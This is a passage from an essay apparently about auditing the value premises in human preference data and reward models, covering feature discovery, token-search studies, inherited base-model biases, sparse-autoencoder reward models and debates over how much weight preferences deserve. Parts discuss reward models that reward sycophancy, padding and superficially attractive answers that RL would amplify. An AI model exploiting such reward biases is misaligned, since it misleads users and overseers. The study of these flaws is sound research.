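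If a feature wins votes in one dataset and loses them in another, the two groups of annotators may still have the same values. Reddit's labels are upvotes on comments written by other people, while PRISM's prompts deal with abortion and religion. A joke that suits a thread about films would be out of place in a medical or religious discussion, so the same person could vote for it in one setting and against it in another. Any statement of a premise recovered from one dataset should therefore include the setting as well as the annotators.

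### How much of the choice the features explain

A list of expressed preferences may leave out most of what decides the votes. To test this, Movva and colleagues predicted votes from the features alone and compared the results with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of winning to a response that won than to one that lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

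| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

An average of two thirds is impressive for about four active features per pair, but the share varies widely between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the list covers nearly everything a reward model of that size can learn. In HH-RLHF, an auditor who published the features as "what the annotators wanted" would leave out more than two thirds of the signal that the reward model picks up. Most of that loss occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied. A prediction from all 1,536 embedding differences reaches only 0.647 on HH-RLHF, perhaps because the embeddings carry too little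 information about how well a response suits its prompt.

The method finds more features than Inverse Constitutional AI, and narrower ones. When each method supplied its ten strongest features for each of five datasets, 43 of Movva and colleagues' 50 features predicted votes after controlling for the others on the same list, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed the voters' dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena and the sustainability effect in Community Alignment. But 21 of its features still helped predict votes when the researchers put both lists into one regression, so an auditor can reasonably use both methods. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes such features as "bottom-up" and adds a "top-down" search, in which language models propose meaningful dimensions that automated discovery may have missed.

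### The sustainability result

Community Alignment's annotators voted heavily against responses that emphasised sustainable and eco-friendly options. Movva and colleagues doubted the obvious premise, that these annotators think sustainability counts against an answer, because 75% of them identify as politically centrist or left-leaning. They therefore re-examined the response pairs.

One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response described a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one opened by saying that sustainability should come first in fashion and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Neither losing response gave the user what they asked for, which alone could explain the votes.

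The way Community Alignment generated its responses makes this explanation more likely. In the first turn of each conversation, a language model wrote three responses under an instruction to express diverse values, and the fourth was its ordinary answer. The model seems to have followed the instruction by attaching a theme to whatever the user asked, so a themed response often competed with one that simply answered the question. Responses also did worse if they emphasised community ties, technology, money or luxury, and those with cultural or spiritual reflections did 25 points worse. A common dislike of answers that change the subject explains this pattern much better than a separate dislike of each theme.

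Some invented numbers show how a true correlation can produce a false premise. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain one response that stresses sustainability and one that doesn't:

| Prompts | Pairs | Sustainable response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Environment is beside the point | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Environment matters to the question | 100 | 62 (62%) |
| All | 1,000 | 332 (33%) |

The overall figure of 33% matches the −34 points in the real data. But when the environment is relevant to the question, these annotators favour the sustainable response. The regression can't show this because its features come from the responses alone, so a relevant mention of sustainability and an irrelevant one can get the same value.

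A reward model takes the prompt as input and could learn the distinction, but with nine irrelevant cases for every relevant one, it may learn to score sustainable answers lower on all prompts. A 33% win rate corresponds to a score difference of −0.7. With a penalty weight of 0.2, reinforcement learning would divide the odds of a sustainable answer by about 33, even when a user asks how to heat a house with less harm to the climate.

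The evidence that the annotators were reacting to irrelevance is good but not conclusive. Political leaning only roughly indicates what someone thinks about sustainability, particularly for people in the centre. The strength of the dislike also varied with annotators' politics and country, which irrelevance alone would not explain. People may forgive a digression more easily when they agree with it, or some annotators may really object to green advice, but the existing labels don't show which.

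### A paired test

New labels could show whether emphasizing sustainability wins votes, if the responses in each pair differed only in that emphasis. Rewriting one response with a language model isn't enough, because the rewrite changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would therefore partly measure the effect of typos.

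Their solution is to rewrite twice. For the outfit question, the first rewrite would remove the environmental argument but keep the suggestion to rent. The second would start from the first and put the argument back. The auditor discards the original and asks annotators to compare the two rewrites, both of which have been through the same process:

effect of the emphasis = votes for the second rewrite − votes for the first

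Both responses now have corrected typos and smoother phrasing, so the effects of these changes cancel out. This works only if the unintended changes are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes a theme. That is doubtful for length, since adding an argument lengthens a response and removing one shortens it, so the auditor should specify a length and check it. The auditor should also start some pairs from responses that originally lacked the theme, because adding a theme and removing one can have effects of different sizes, and the original labels mix the two.

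Reber and colleagues designed the method to test reward models, but it also works with human votes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to make 100 pairs for each of five features, and collected three votes on every pair. Length, vagueness and flattery of the user were linked to people's votes about as strongly as in an ordinary preference dataset. The link was substantially stronger for lists and similar structure, and weaker for technical jargon. In the ordinary data, a response with jargon beat one without it 54% of the time, which an auditor might have taken as a mild preference for jargon. Some of the differences may arise because the controlled pairs used other prompts and annotators, and because a feature stands out more when nothing else varies. Even so, the ordinary data gave a poor estimate of the feature's own effect for two of the five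 features.

For sustainability, the auditor needs to vary the prompts as well as the responses. One set of prompts should have nothing to do with the environment, like the request for an outfit. In another, the environment should be one consideration among several without the user raising it, as in "What should I think about when replacing my boiler?" A further set of pairs should use the unrelated prompts again but add a different theme, such as technology. The possible explanations predict different results:

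| Explanation for the original votes | Sustainability, unrelated prompt | Sustainability, relevant prompt | Technology, unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators count sustainability against an answer | Loses | Loses | About even |
| Annotators dislike answers that change the subject | Loses | About even, or wins | Loses |
| The themed responses left out practical help | About even | About even | About even |

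The last row follows because both rewrites keep the practical help. With one vote on each of 200 pairs per column, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a win rate and about 5 points for the difference between two columns. This sample is large enough to distinguish a 33% win rate from an even split. If more than one explanation is partly true, the results will fall between the rows.

A simpler test is to change the prompt and keep the responses the same. The auditor could show annotators the original pair about formal outfits, but add to the user's message that she doesn't want to buy something she will wear only once. If the suggestion to rent now wins, relevance clearly affects votes. This test avoids the problems of rewriting responses, but it can't show that annotators themselves value sustainability, since someone who doesn't could still think an assistant should respect the user's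 wishes.

If the results favour the explanation about changing the subject, the auditor should replace the original premise with a more accurate one, roughly that an assistant should not raise a cause the user didn't ask about. This is also a value premise, and people may dispute it. Someone who thinks environmental harm is serious enough might want a chatbot to mention it unprompted, just as one might want it to mention the father's risk of falling even if his daughter had asked only about the cost of a carer.

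### Annotators' own reasons

Annotators for Community Alignment explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Movva and colleagues didn't use these explanations to find features, so they could also check the features against them. They used GPT-5 to judge, for 5,000 pairs, whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen features that were inactive in the pair.

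The difference is far too large to be chance, but the test measures only whether the features and the explanations concern the same topics, not whether they agree about what people prefer. The judge was told that direction didn't matter, so the feature "does not discuss AI" would count as a match if the annotator had praised the discussion of AI.

The comparison with inactive features is also a weak test, because active features describe how the responses differ, and people explaining a choice naturally describe the response they chose. An annotator who picked a bicycle route because it was shorter might well mention that it came as a list. The explanation would then match the list feature even if the format had no influence on the vote. A stricter test would compare active features that predict votes with active features that don't. If annotators mentioned both equally often, the matches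 would show only that the feature names describe the responses correctly.

An auditor also can't take annotators' explanations at face value. Wu's participants readily justified responses they had rejected, and 39 of 50 missed all four swaps they were shown. Wu connects this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people usually make moral judgments quickly and automatically, and reason about them afterwards. If that is right, stated reasons may be least reliable for the value-laden choices that an auditor most wants to understand. Wu's suggestions include having annotators state their criteria before they choose. An auditor could then test whether the criteria predict the choices, although stating them might change how people choose.

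Written reasons are still a quick way to decide which explanations to check with a paired test. For the sustainability result, an auditor could collect the reasons annotators gave when a sustainable response lost, and count how often they said it missed the question and how often they objected to the advice. At least one annotator's reason is evidence against a general dislike. This person chose a response about a paella restaurant in Barcelona and cited its organic, locally sourced and sustainable ingredients.

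## Inspecting the trained reward model

Even a correct explanation of annotators' choices may not describe the reward model, whose scores are used to train the language model. A reward model may fail to learn a premise that decided only a few hundred labels out of a hundred thousand. It may also give high scores to something no annotator asked for, because it starts as a language model with existing biases and the labels cover a tiny part of what it will have to score.

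An auditor can test a reward model much more thoroughly than they can test a group of annotators. The model scores a response in a fraction of a second and always gives the same response the same score, so the auditor can compare hundreds of thousands of responses that nobody has labelled. The difficulty is choosing responses whose scores reveal something about values.

### Scoring every one-word answer

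In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used single-token responses, the shortest possible. Their method, exhaustive token search, uses a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens include words, parts of words, punctuation and fragments of code. The researchers tested ten public reward models, four built from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and six from Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models.

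Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The Gemma-based one scored forms of "love" highest, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based one scored "freedom" narrowly ahead of "love", and gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

The lowest scores were more troubling. They went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and to code fragments in the Llama-based one. But both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". These scores look more like a penalty for mentioning the groups at all than a negative judgment of them. When the researchers searched for two-token answers with the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately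 in the rejected responses of safety datasets. A language model trained on these scores could learn to avoid talking about these groups, even if no annotator wanted that.

Asking the opposite question is therefore an important check. Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, so a high score on one question doesn't show that a model encodes a preference for what the word stands for. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for the words' emotional tone, this effect was statistically significant in two of the ten models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Annotators are unlikely to prefer an answer because it is a common word, and the researchers suspect the tendency comes from the base models.

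Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. For two items picked at random, the visitors' ranking and a typical reward model's have the same order about 65% of the time, while two reward models' rankings have the same order about 78% of the time (calculated from average rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55). The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Black people" ranked about 200th for the visitors and about 6,600th for the models. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could look up more context. But the gap for "Black people" is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and it fits the penalty on naming groups.

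The study offered only tentative evidence that base models cause such differences. Models with the same base ranked words more similarly, but position on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted similarity much better, and the base model added little predictive power beyond leaderboard position. The ten models also differed in their training data and methods.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

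In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models more broadly and did training runs of their own to isolate the effect of the base model. They used psychologists' lists of words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

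The researchers varied the question's wording in three places, with three options for each, which gave 27 positive versions ("the best thing in the world") and 27 negative ones ("the most terrible thing ever"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply scored words like "love" highly would have favoured them on both kinds of question.

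The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation. If the ranks follow bell curves, a random result from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time. The difference is relative, so it would be wrong to report that the Llama-based models valued freedom above love in general. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

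A second set of word lists, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction on both sets of questions, so they may reflect how the models score the words themselves, regardless of the question.

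Christian and colleagues then looked for the same leanings in the language models that the reward models came from. They compared the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to each word as an answer, and found the same pattern both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions, which had seen little or no preference data. They also asked which reward scores would turn one language model into the other. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a response by an amount that depends on its score, so one can work backwards from the change in odds to the score. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, their measure is:

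score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p)

The logarithm is positive if Llama favours the word, and the first factor keeps very unlikely words from getting large scores. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the score is 0.4 × ln(1/3), or about −0.44. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero, despite the thousandfold increase. The researchers applied the measure to 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

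### Training on identical labels

The most direct evidence comes from reward models the researchers trained themselves. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on the same labels, with the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In one run, on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

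The two models differed most at the start of training. Training on the preference labels narrowed the gap, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". About a third of the way through, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing, so the models still disagreed when training ended.

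The gap between the two models depended on the number of labels and little on their source. With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew, and the models came close only at roughly 100,000. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to study disagreement, each have only about a tenth as many pairs.

In other cases, even 100,000 comparisons may not be enough to close the gap between models. When the researchers added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, it favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow over 106,000 comparisons of training on Skywork, and if anything seemed to widen. Another developer's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer's training method was designed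 to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its leanings.

The figure of 100,000 is specific to this setup. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of base and dataset, so chance could have affected individual results. They also used a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training the whole model may or may not overcome the base's leanings sooner.

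One-word answers are also limited evidence, because people rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever and preference datasets contain few such questions. The labels may therefore have little influence on these scores and leave the base model's leanings in place. Those leanings could have less effect on ordinary questions with plenty of labels. The first study searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar themes, but many of the results were barely grammatical and came from one Gemma-based model. Neither study tested whether a Llama-based reward model would score the father's independence above his children's duty in a full paragraph of advice, or whether a language model trained on its scores would give different advice.

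An auditor can't attribute a premise to annotators just because the reward model trained on their labels reflects it. Suppose a company finds that its Llama-based reward model scores advice that stresses independence higher, and reports that its annotators value autonomy. A Gemma-based model trained on the same labels might have shown a weaker preference, or none. To support its claim, the company needs evidence from the labels themselves or from a second reward model with a different base. Developers usually choose a base model for its performance and cost, but their choice can also affect which values the reward model reflects.

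### Whose survey answers reward models match

Scores can also show which people's opinions a reward model resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven public reward models on multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion and on conversations from PRISM. For each survey question, the models scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages using the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

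How well a model matched people depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But how well the models matched each group, relative to other groups, was largely similar across models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was highest among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero between citizens and non-citizens. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

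A reward model that scores every option equally could produce part of this pattern, so the results don't necessarily show whose values the models reflect. Suppose a question has three ordered options, and a divided group splits 50/30/20 among them while a united group splits 90/5/5. The equal-scoring model gets a match of 0.85 with the divided group and 0.58 with the united one. If people with extreme views tend to agree with one another, such a model would match them poorly. An auditor who repeats the test should include an even split across the options as a baseline, and give weight only to groups that a model matches better or worse than the baseline does.

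Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a person's characteristics, such as sex or age, to the prompt. This had very little effect, and the models often matched the target group better without it. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will apply a group's values just because the prompt names the group.

Tests for stereotypes gave less uniform results. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model never scored such an answer highest in the entire test, while another tended to prefer it even when the text identified the culprit. Most of the study's data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

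### Breaking a score into named features

Token search and surveys examine only a reward model's inputs and outputs. A sparse autoencoder can show part of what happens inside. Movva and colleagues used one to find features in preference data, without looking at any reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built in.

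They first trained the autoencoder on the internal representations halfway through a Llama model, taken at the end of each sentence in a large body of web text. They then discarded the model's later layers and connected the autoencoder's features directly to the score. With z for how active a feature is in a response and w for its weight, the score is a simple sum:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + ...

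Training on preference labels sets the weights and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which fewer than 200 are active for any response. GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them.

| Name of feature | Weight | Example passage |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Advice on making a program easier to maintain |
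| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | Advice never to ask for sensitive information by email |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

If the ethics feature had an activity of 100, it would add about 0.07 to the score. An auditor can calculate every active feature's contribution this way to see exactly what made up the total, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model. The design doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size.

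Each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, but its name is a guess. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature also activated on an offer to answer any other questions, which has nothing to do with ethics, so it may partly reward polite closing lines. Nearly 200 features contribute to each score, so a few accurately named ones may account for only a small part of it.

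Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant, then scored the RewardBench 2 responses again. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores hardly changed. Because the score is a sum, increasing a positive weight must raise it wherever the feature is active, so the small change in the other scores is the more informative result. It shows that the feature is rarely active outside safe answers to risky prompts. The test doesn't show why annotators preferred those answers.

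SARM requires a developer to build the reward model in a particular way. SAFER, a method by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead adds a sparse autoencoder to a reward model that already exists. The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on their internal representations. To find the relevant features, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻):

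contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts on their relevance to safety and gave 32 of them the top rating. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

The feature with the strongest contrast shows that features are still hard to interpret. GPT-4o described it as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its reported contrast is +0.59, which by the formula means it was more active in the chosen responses. If the sign is right, the feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains why a request is wrong.

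Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to change the training data rather than altering the features themselves. They found pairs in which the chosen response appeared less safe than the rejected one, removed the worst 4%, and trained new reward models. Safety accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% for the smaller model and 94.3% for the larger. When they reversed the labels on the pairs that most favoured safety, safety accuracy fell sharply but performance on ordinary chat hardly changed. The features therefore identify which labels affect what the reward model learns about safety. An auditor who finds a feature for, say, leaving decisions to the individual could use the same method to find the labels most likely to have produced it, and read those first.

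### Editing one property of a response

Even when features have been named, a reward model may not respond to what the names describe. The auditor can test this by editing one property of a response and comparing the scores. This is similar to a paired test with annotators but costs far less. The auditor still has to decide which properties to edit.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another, such as answering the question in the first sentence. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. The researchers trained the first model to favour suggestions that passed both tests.

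Requiring both results protects against some side effects of rewriting. If the editor also fixes typos and the reward model scores clean text higher, both scores will tend to rise, so the explanation will pass the first test but may fail the second. Length effects are harder to rule out, as they are when rewriting a response twice.

The table shows how many explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations per pair. The comparison method picks from a fixed list of attributes.

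| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If each edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. GPT-4o's plausible explanations passed only moderately more often, and even the best explainer failed more than half the time. An auditor should therefore test a language model's explanation of why a reward model preferred a response before reporting it.

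From 50 pairs scored by the Mistral model, He and colleagues identified six suspect features that it tended to favour: padding, formal language, restating the user's situation, covering more than the user asked, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the plain answer is around 70%. One padded version repeats this in other words, and another adds that the speaker is 80–90% confident.

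Calling these habits biases itself requires a value premise. Restating the user's situation may be empty flattery, or it may reassure the worried daughter that the adviser has understood her. The researchers had a language model pick out the behaviours that seemed unrelated to real quality, so what counted as a bias depended on the model's standard of quality. For habits like these, the auditor should also ask people which version they prefer.

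### Which biases yielded to correction

He et al. tried to correct the six habits with new training pairs. They kept the response that people had preferred and rewrote the rejected one to include a habit, so that the reward model would learn to prefer the better answer even when the other showed the habit. As a control, they trained the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models fall for superficially attractive answers.

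| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement, so the targeted rewriting accounts for less than half of it. Most of the gain came from off-topic answers, where the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 47% to 74%. Accuracy on sycophantic answers rose by four points in one model and one point in another, and fell by two in the third. Ordinary pairs alone lowered this accuracy in all three models, as one would expect if ordinary labels reflect some preference for agreement.

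Fein and colleagues attempted a more surgical correction, which doesn't require retraining. They collected responses that differ in one property, such as length, and averaged the reward model's internal representations of each kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one. For any new response with representation h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

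corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The score can no longer depend on that direction. This works if the model represents the property along a single direction that carries little other useful information.

| Bias | How the researchers tested for it | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Wrote correct maths answers in about 170 or 480 words | An older model favoured long answers, several newer ones penalised them | Gap narrowed |
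| Dislike of hedging | Added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers | All five models preferred wrong answers without it | Weaker in all five |
| Position | Moved the correct option around a list | Results shifted by 2% to 28% | Weaker in three of five |
| Agreement with the user | Added the user's wrong suggestion | Present in all five | Fell only with side effects |
| Style of particular language models | Compared scores with how typical the text was of each model | Weak but present in all five | Too mixed with content for one direction |

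The result for length shows that developers can introduce one premise while trying to remove another. Developers of the newer models had curated their data to stop reward models from favouring long answers. As a result, some of these models chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one too often. Annotators' labels would not explain that preference, since in many datasets they favour longer answers.

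Reward models may, however, have learned to penalize hedging from people, since some annotators, including the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, do vote against expressions of uncertainty. This penalty can still override accuracy. Adding doubt to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After correction, the models preferred direct answers for questions they got right and hedged answers for questions they got wrong, which is close to what a sensible reader would want.

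The strength of the correction also matters. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the correct answer. For one Qwen-based model, removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much reduced it to almost zero. For a Llama-based model, even the standard correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the model's preference for confidence had carried information about accuracy.

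Applying the corrections for length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction also carried over from maths to other subjects. In the older model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

Sensitivity to style may be the hardest of these biases to notice. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of ten language models' writing, relative to the others. The correlations with reward scores averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, accounting for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked. A reward model may therefore prefer advice about independence partly because the advice reads like a familiar language model's writing. An auditor can reduce this risk by having the same language model write both responses in a test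 pair.

### Tracing a premise to its source

Edited pairs also let an auditor compare annotators with reward models directly. For the care question, the auditor could write a few hundred prompts about ageing parents, with two responses to each that differ only in whether they stress independence or duty. Annotators vote on the pairs, and two reward models score them, both trained on the original labels but from different base models. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the votes and scores to the same units for comparison.

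| Annotators | First reward model | Second reward model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour independence | Favours it | Favours it | Both models learned it from the labels |
| Favour independence | Even | Even | The labels had too few relevant pairs to teach it |
| Even | Favours it | Even | The first base model supplied it |
| Even | Favours it | Favours it | Both base models share it, or both learned it from a related feature of the labels |

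None of these explanations is certain. In the first row, both base models might have leaned towards independence anyway, and the annotators' agreement with them could be a coincidence. A third base model that leaned the other way would make a stronger test. The annotators should also resemble those who gave the original labels, or a difference between the two groups could be mistaken for a failure of training.

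Auditors often have only one reward model and no budget to train another. If the developer saved copies during training, the auditor can score the edited pairs with each copy. A preference that is strongest in the earliest copies and then fades probably came from the base model, as with "love" and "freedom" in the Gemma and Llama runs. A preference that grows during training is more likely to come from the labels, but growth is not reliable evidence of this, because the Qwen-based model's difference from the others seemed to grow even though all of them had learned from the same labels.

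## Deciding whether to correct, keep or personalise a recovered premise

Suppose an auditor has shown that a reward model favours the father's independence, that it learned this from the labels, and that the annotators stand by the premise when they read it stated plainly. The developer still doesn't know whether a chatbot should act on it. What people choose or believe can't settle what a model ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that learning from behaviour still requires someone to make moral decisions about whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who are cruel or unreasonable.

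The developer can correct the premise, keep it and disclose it, or let it vary from user to user. The choice depends partly on how much authority annotators' preferences have, which is in dispute.

### How much weight preferences deserve

The case for deferring to annotators is that their choices are the best available evidence of what people want from a chatbot. A developer who overrules them replaces their judgment with that of a few employees. Gabriel rejects preferences as the final standard but grants that preference data are accessible, that economists have studied preferences thoroughly, and that a system sensitive to them is less likely to do things nobody wants. Harsanyi's theorem, which economists use to justify maximising average benefit, provides a theoretical argument for building a model around people's combined preferences.

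Gabriel raises three objections. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for less than she deserves. In the care example, a woman whose family always expected her to look after relatives might vote for the duty answer because it has never occurred to her that she could refuse. Her label would look the same as one from a person who had thought about it and agreed.

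One remedy is to count only informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew the facts and reasoned well. This corrects for false beliefs, such as an annotator's belief that old people always die within a year of entering a care home. But a well-informed annotator can still be malicious, and someone has to decide which corrections make a preference "informed".

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preference labels often don't record the kind of preference that Harsanyi's theorem is about. They distinguish elicited preferences, which are what a person reports when asked a particular question, from welfare preferences, which concern her own good, and all-things-considered preferences, which also account for morality and other people. In their example, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write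 copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that users would enjoy the model, but poor evidence about whether the company should offer it. Similarly, an annotator might find the independence answer more helpful, prefer the duty answer if the father were her own, and think that a chatbot should take neither side.

On this view, annotators mostly judge how well a response meets a standard suited to the model's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, for a general assistant, this standard includes admitting uncertainty about what the user values, leaving hard choices to her, and not harming other people on her behalf. Even if 70% of annotators chose A over B, an answer that helped the daughter think the decision through might meet the standard better than either.

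Somebody then has to set the standard. Gabriel thinks that even a developer who had found the true morality couldn't persuade everyone of it, and that building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He asks instead which principles people could accept as free and equal participants, perhaps for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious traditionalist and a liberal might both accept that a chatbot shouldn't pressure a family into a decision, the traditionalist out of respect for families and the liberal out of respect for individuals. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising starting point but warns that shared words can hide disagreement. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but substantial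 disagreement about what they mean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the affected people to negotiate the standards. Those people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a developer can use norms people would hypothetically accept, that groups can have separate systems where the effects on outsiders are small, and that people will agree on a few norms more easily than on a way to weigh everyone's preferences. The first reply is the weakest because someone has to guess what people would accept, and here that would usually be the developer.

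Real negotiation also relies on votes and stated opinions, so critics of preference labels still need evidence about what people prefer. They want people to judge rules and consider how those rules affect others, whereas a label records a judgment of one answer. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that any such procedure has to separate legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. A developer can start with premises that cause preventable harm, because the case for correcting labels is strongest there.

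### Correcting the labels

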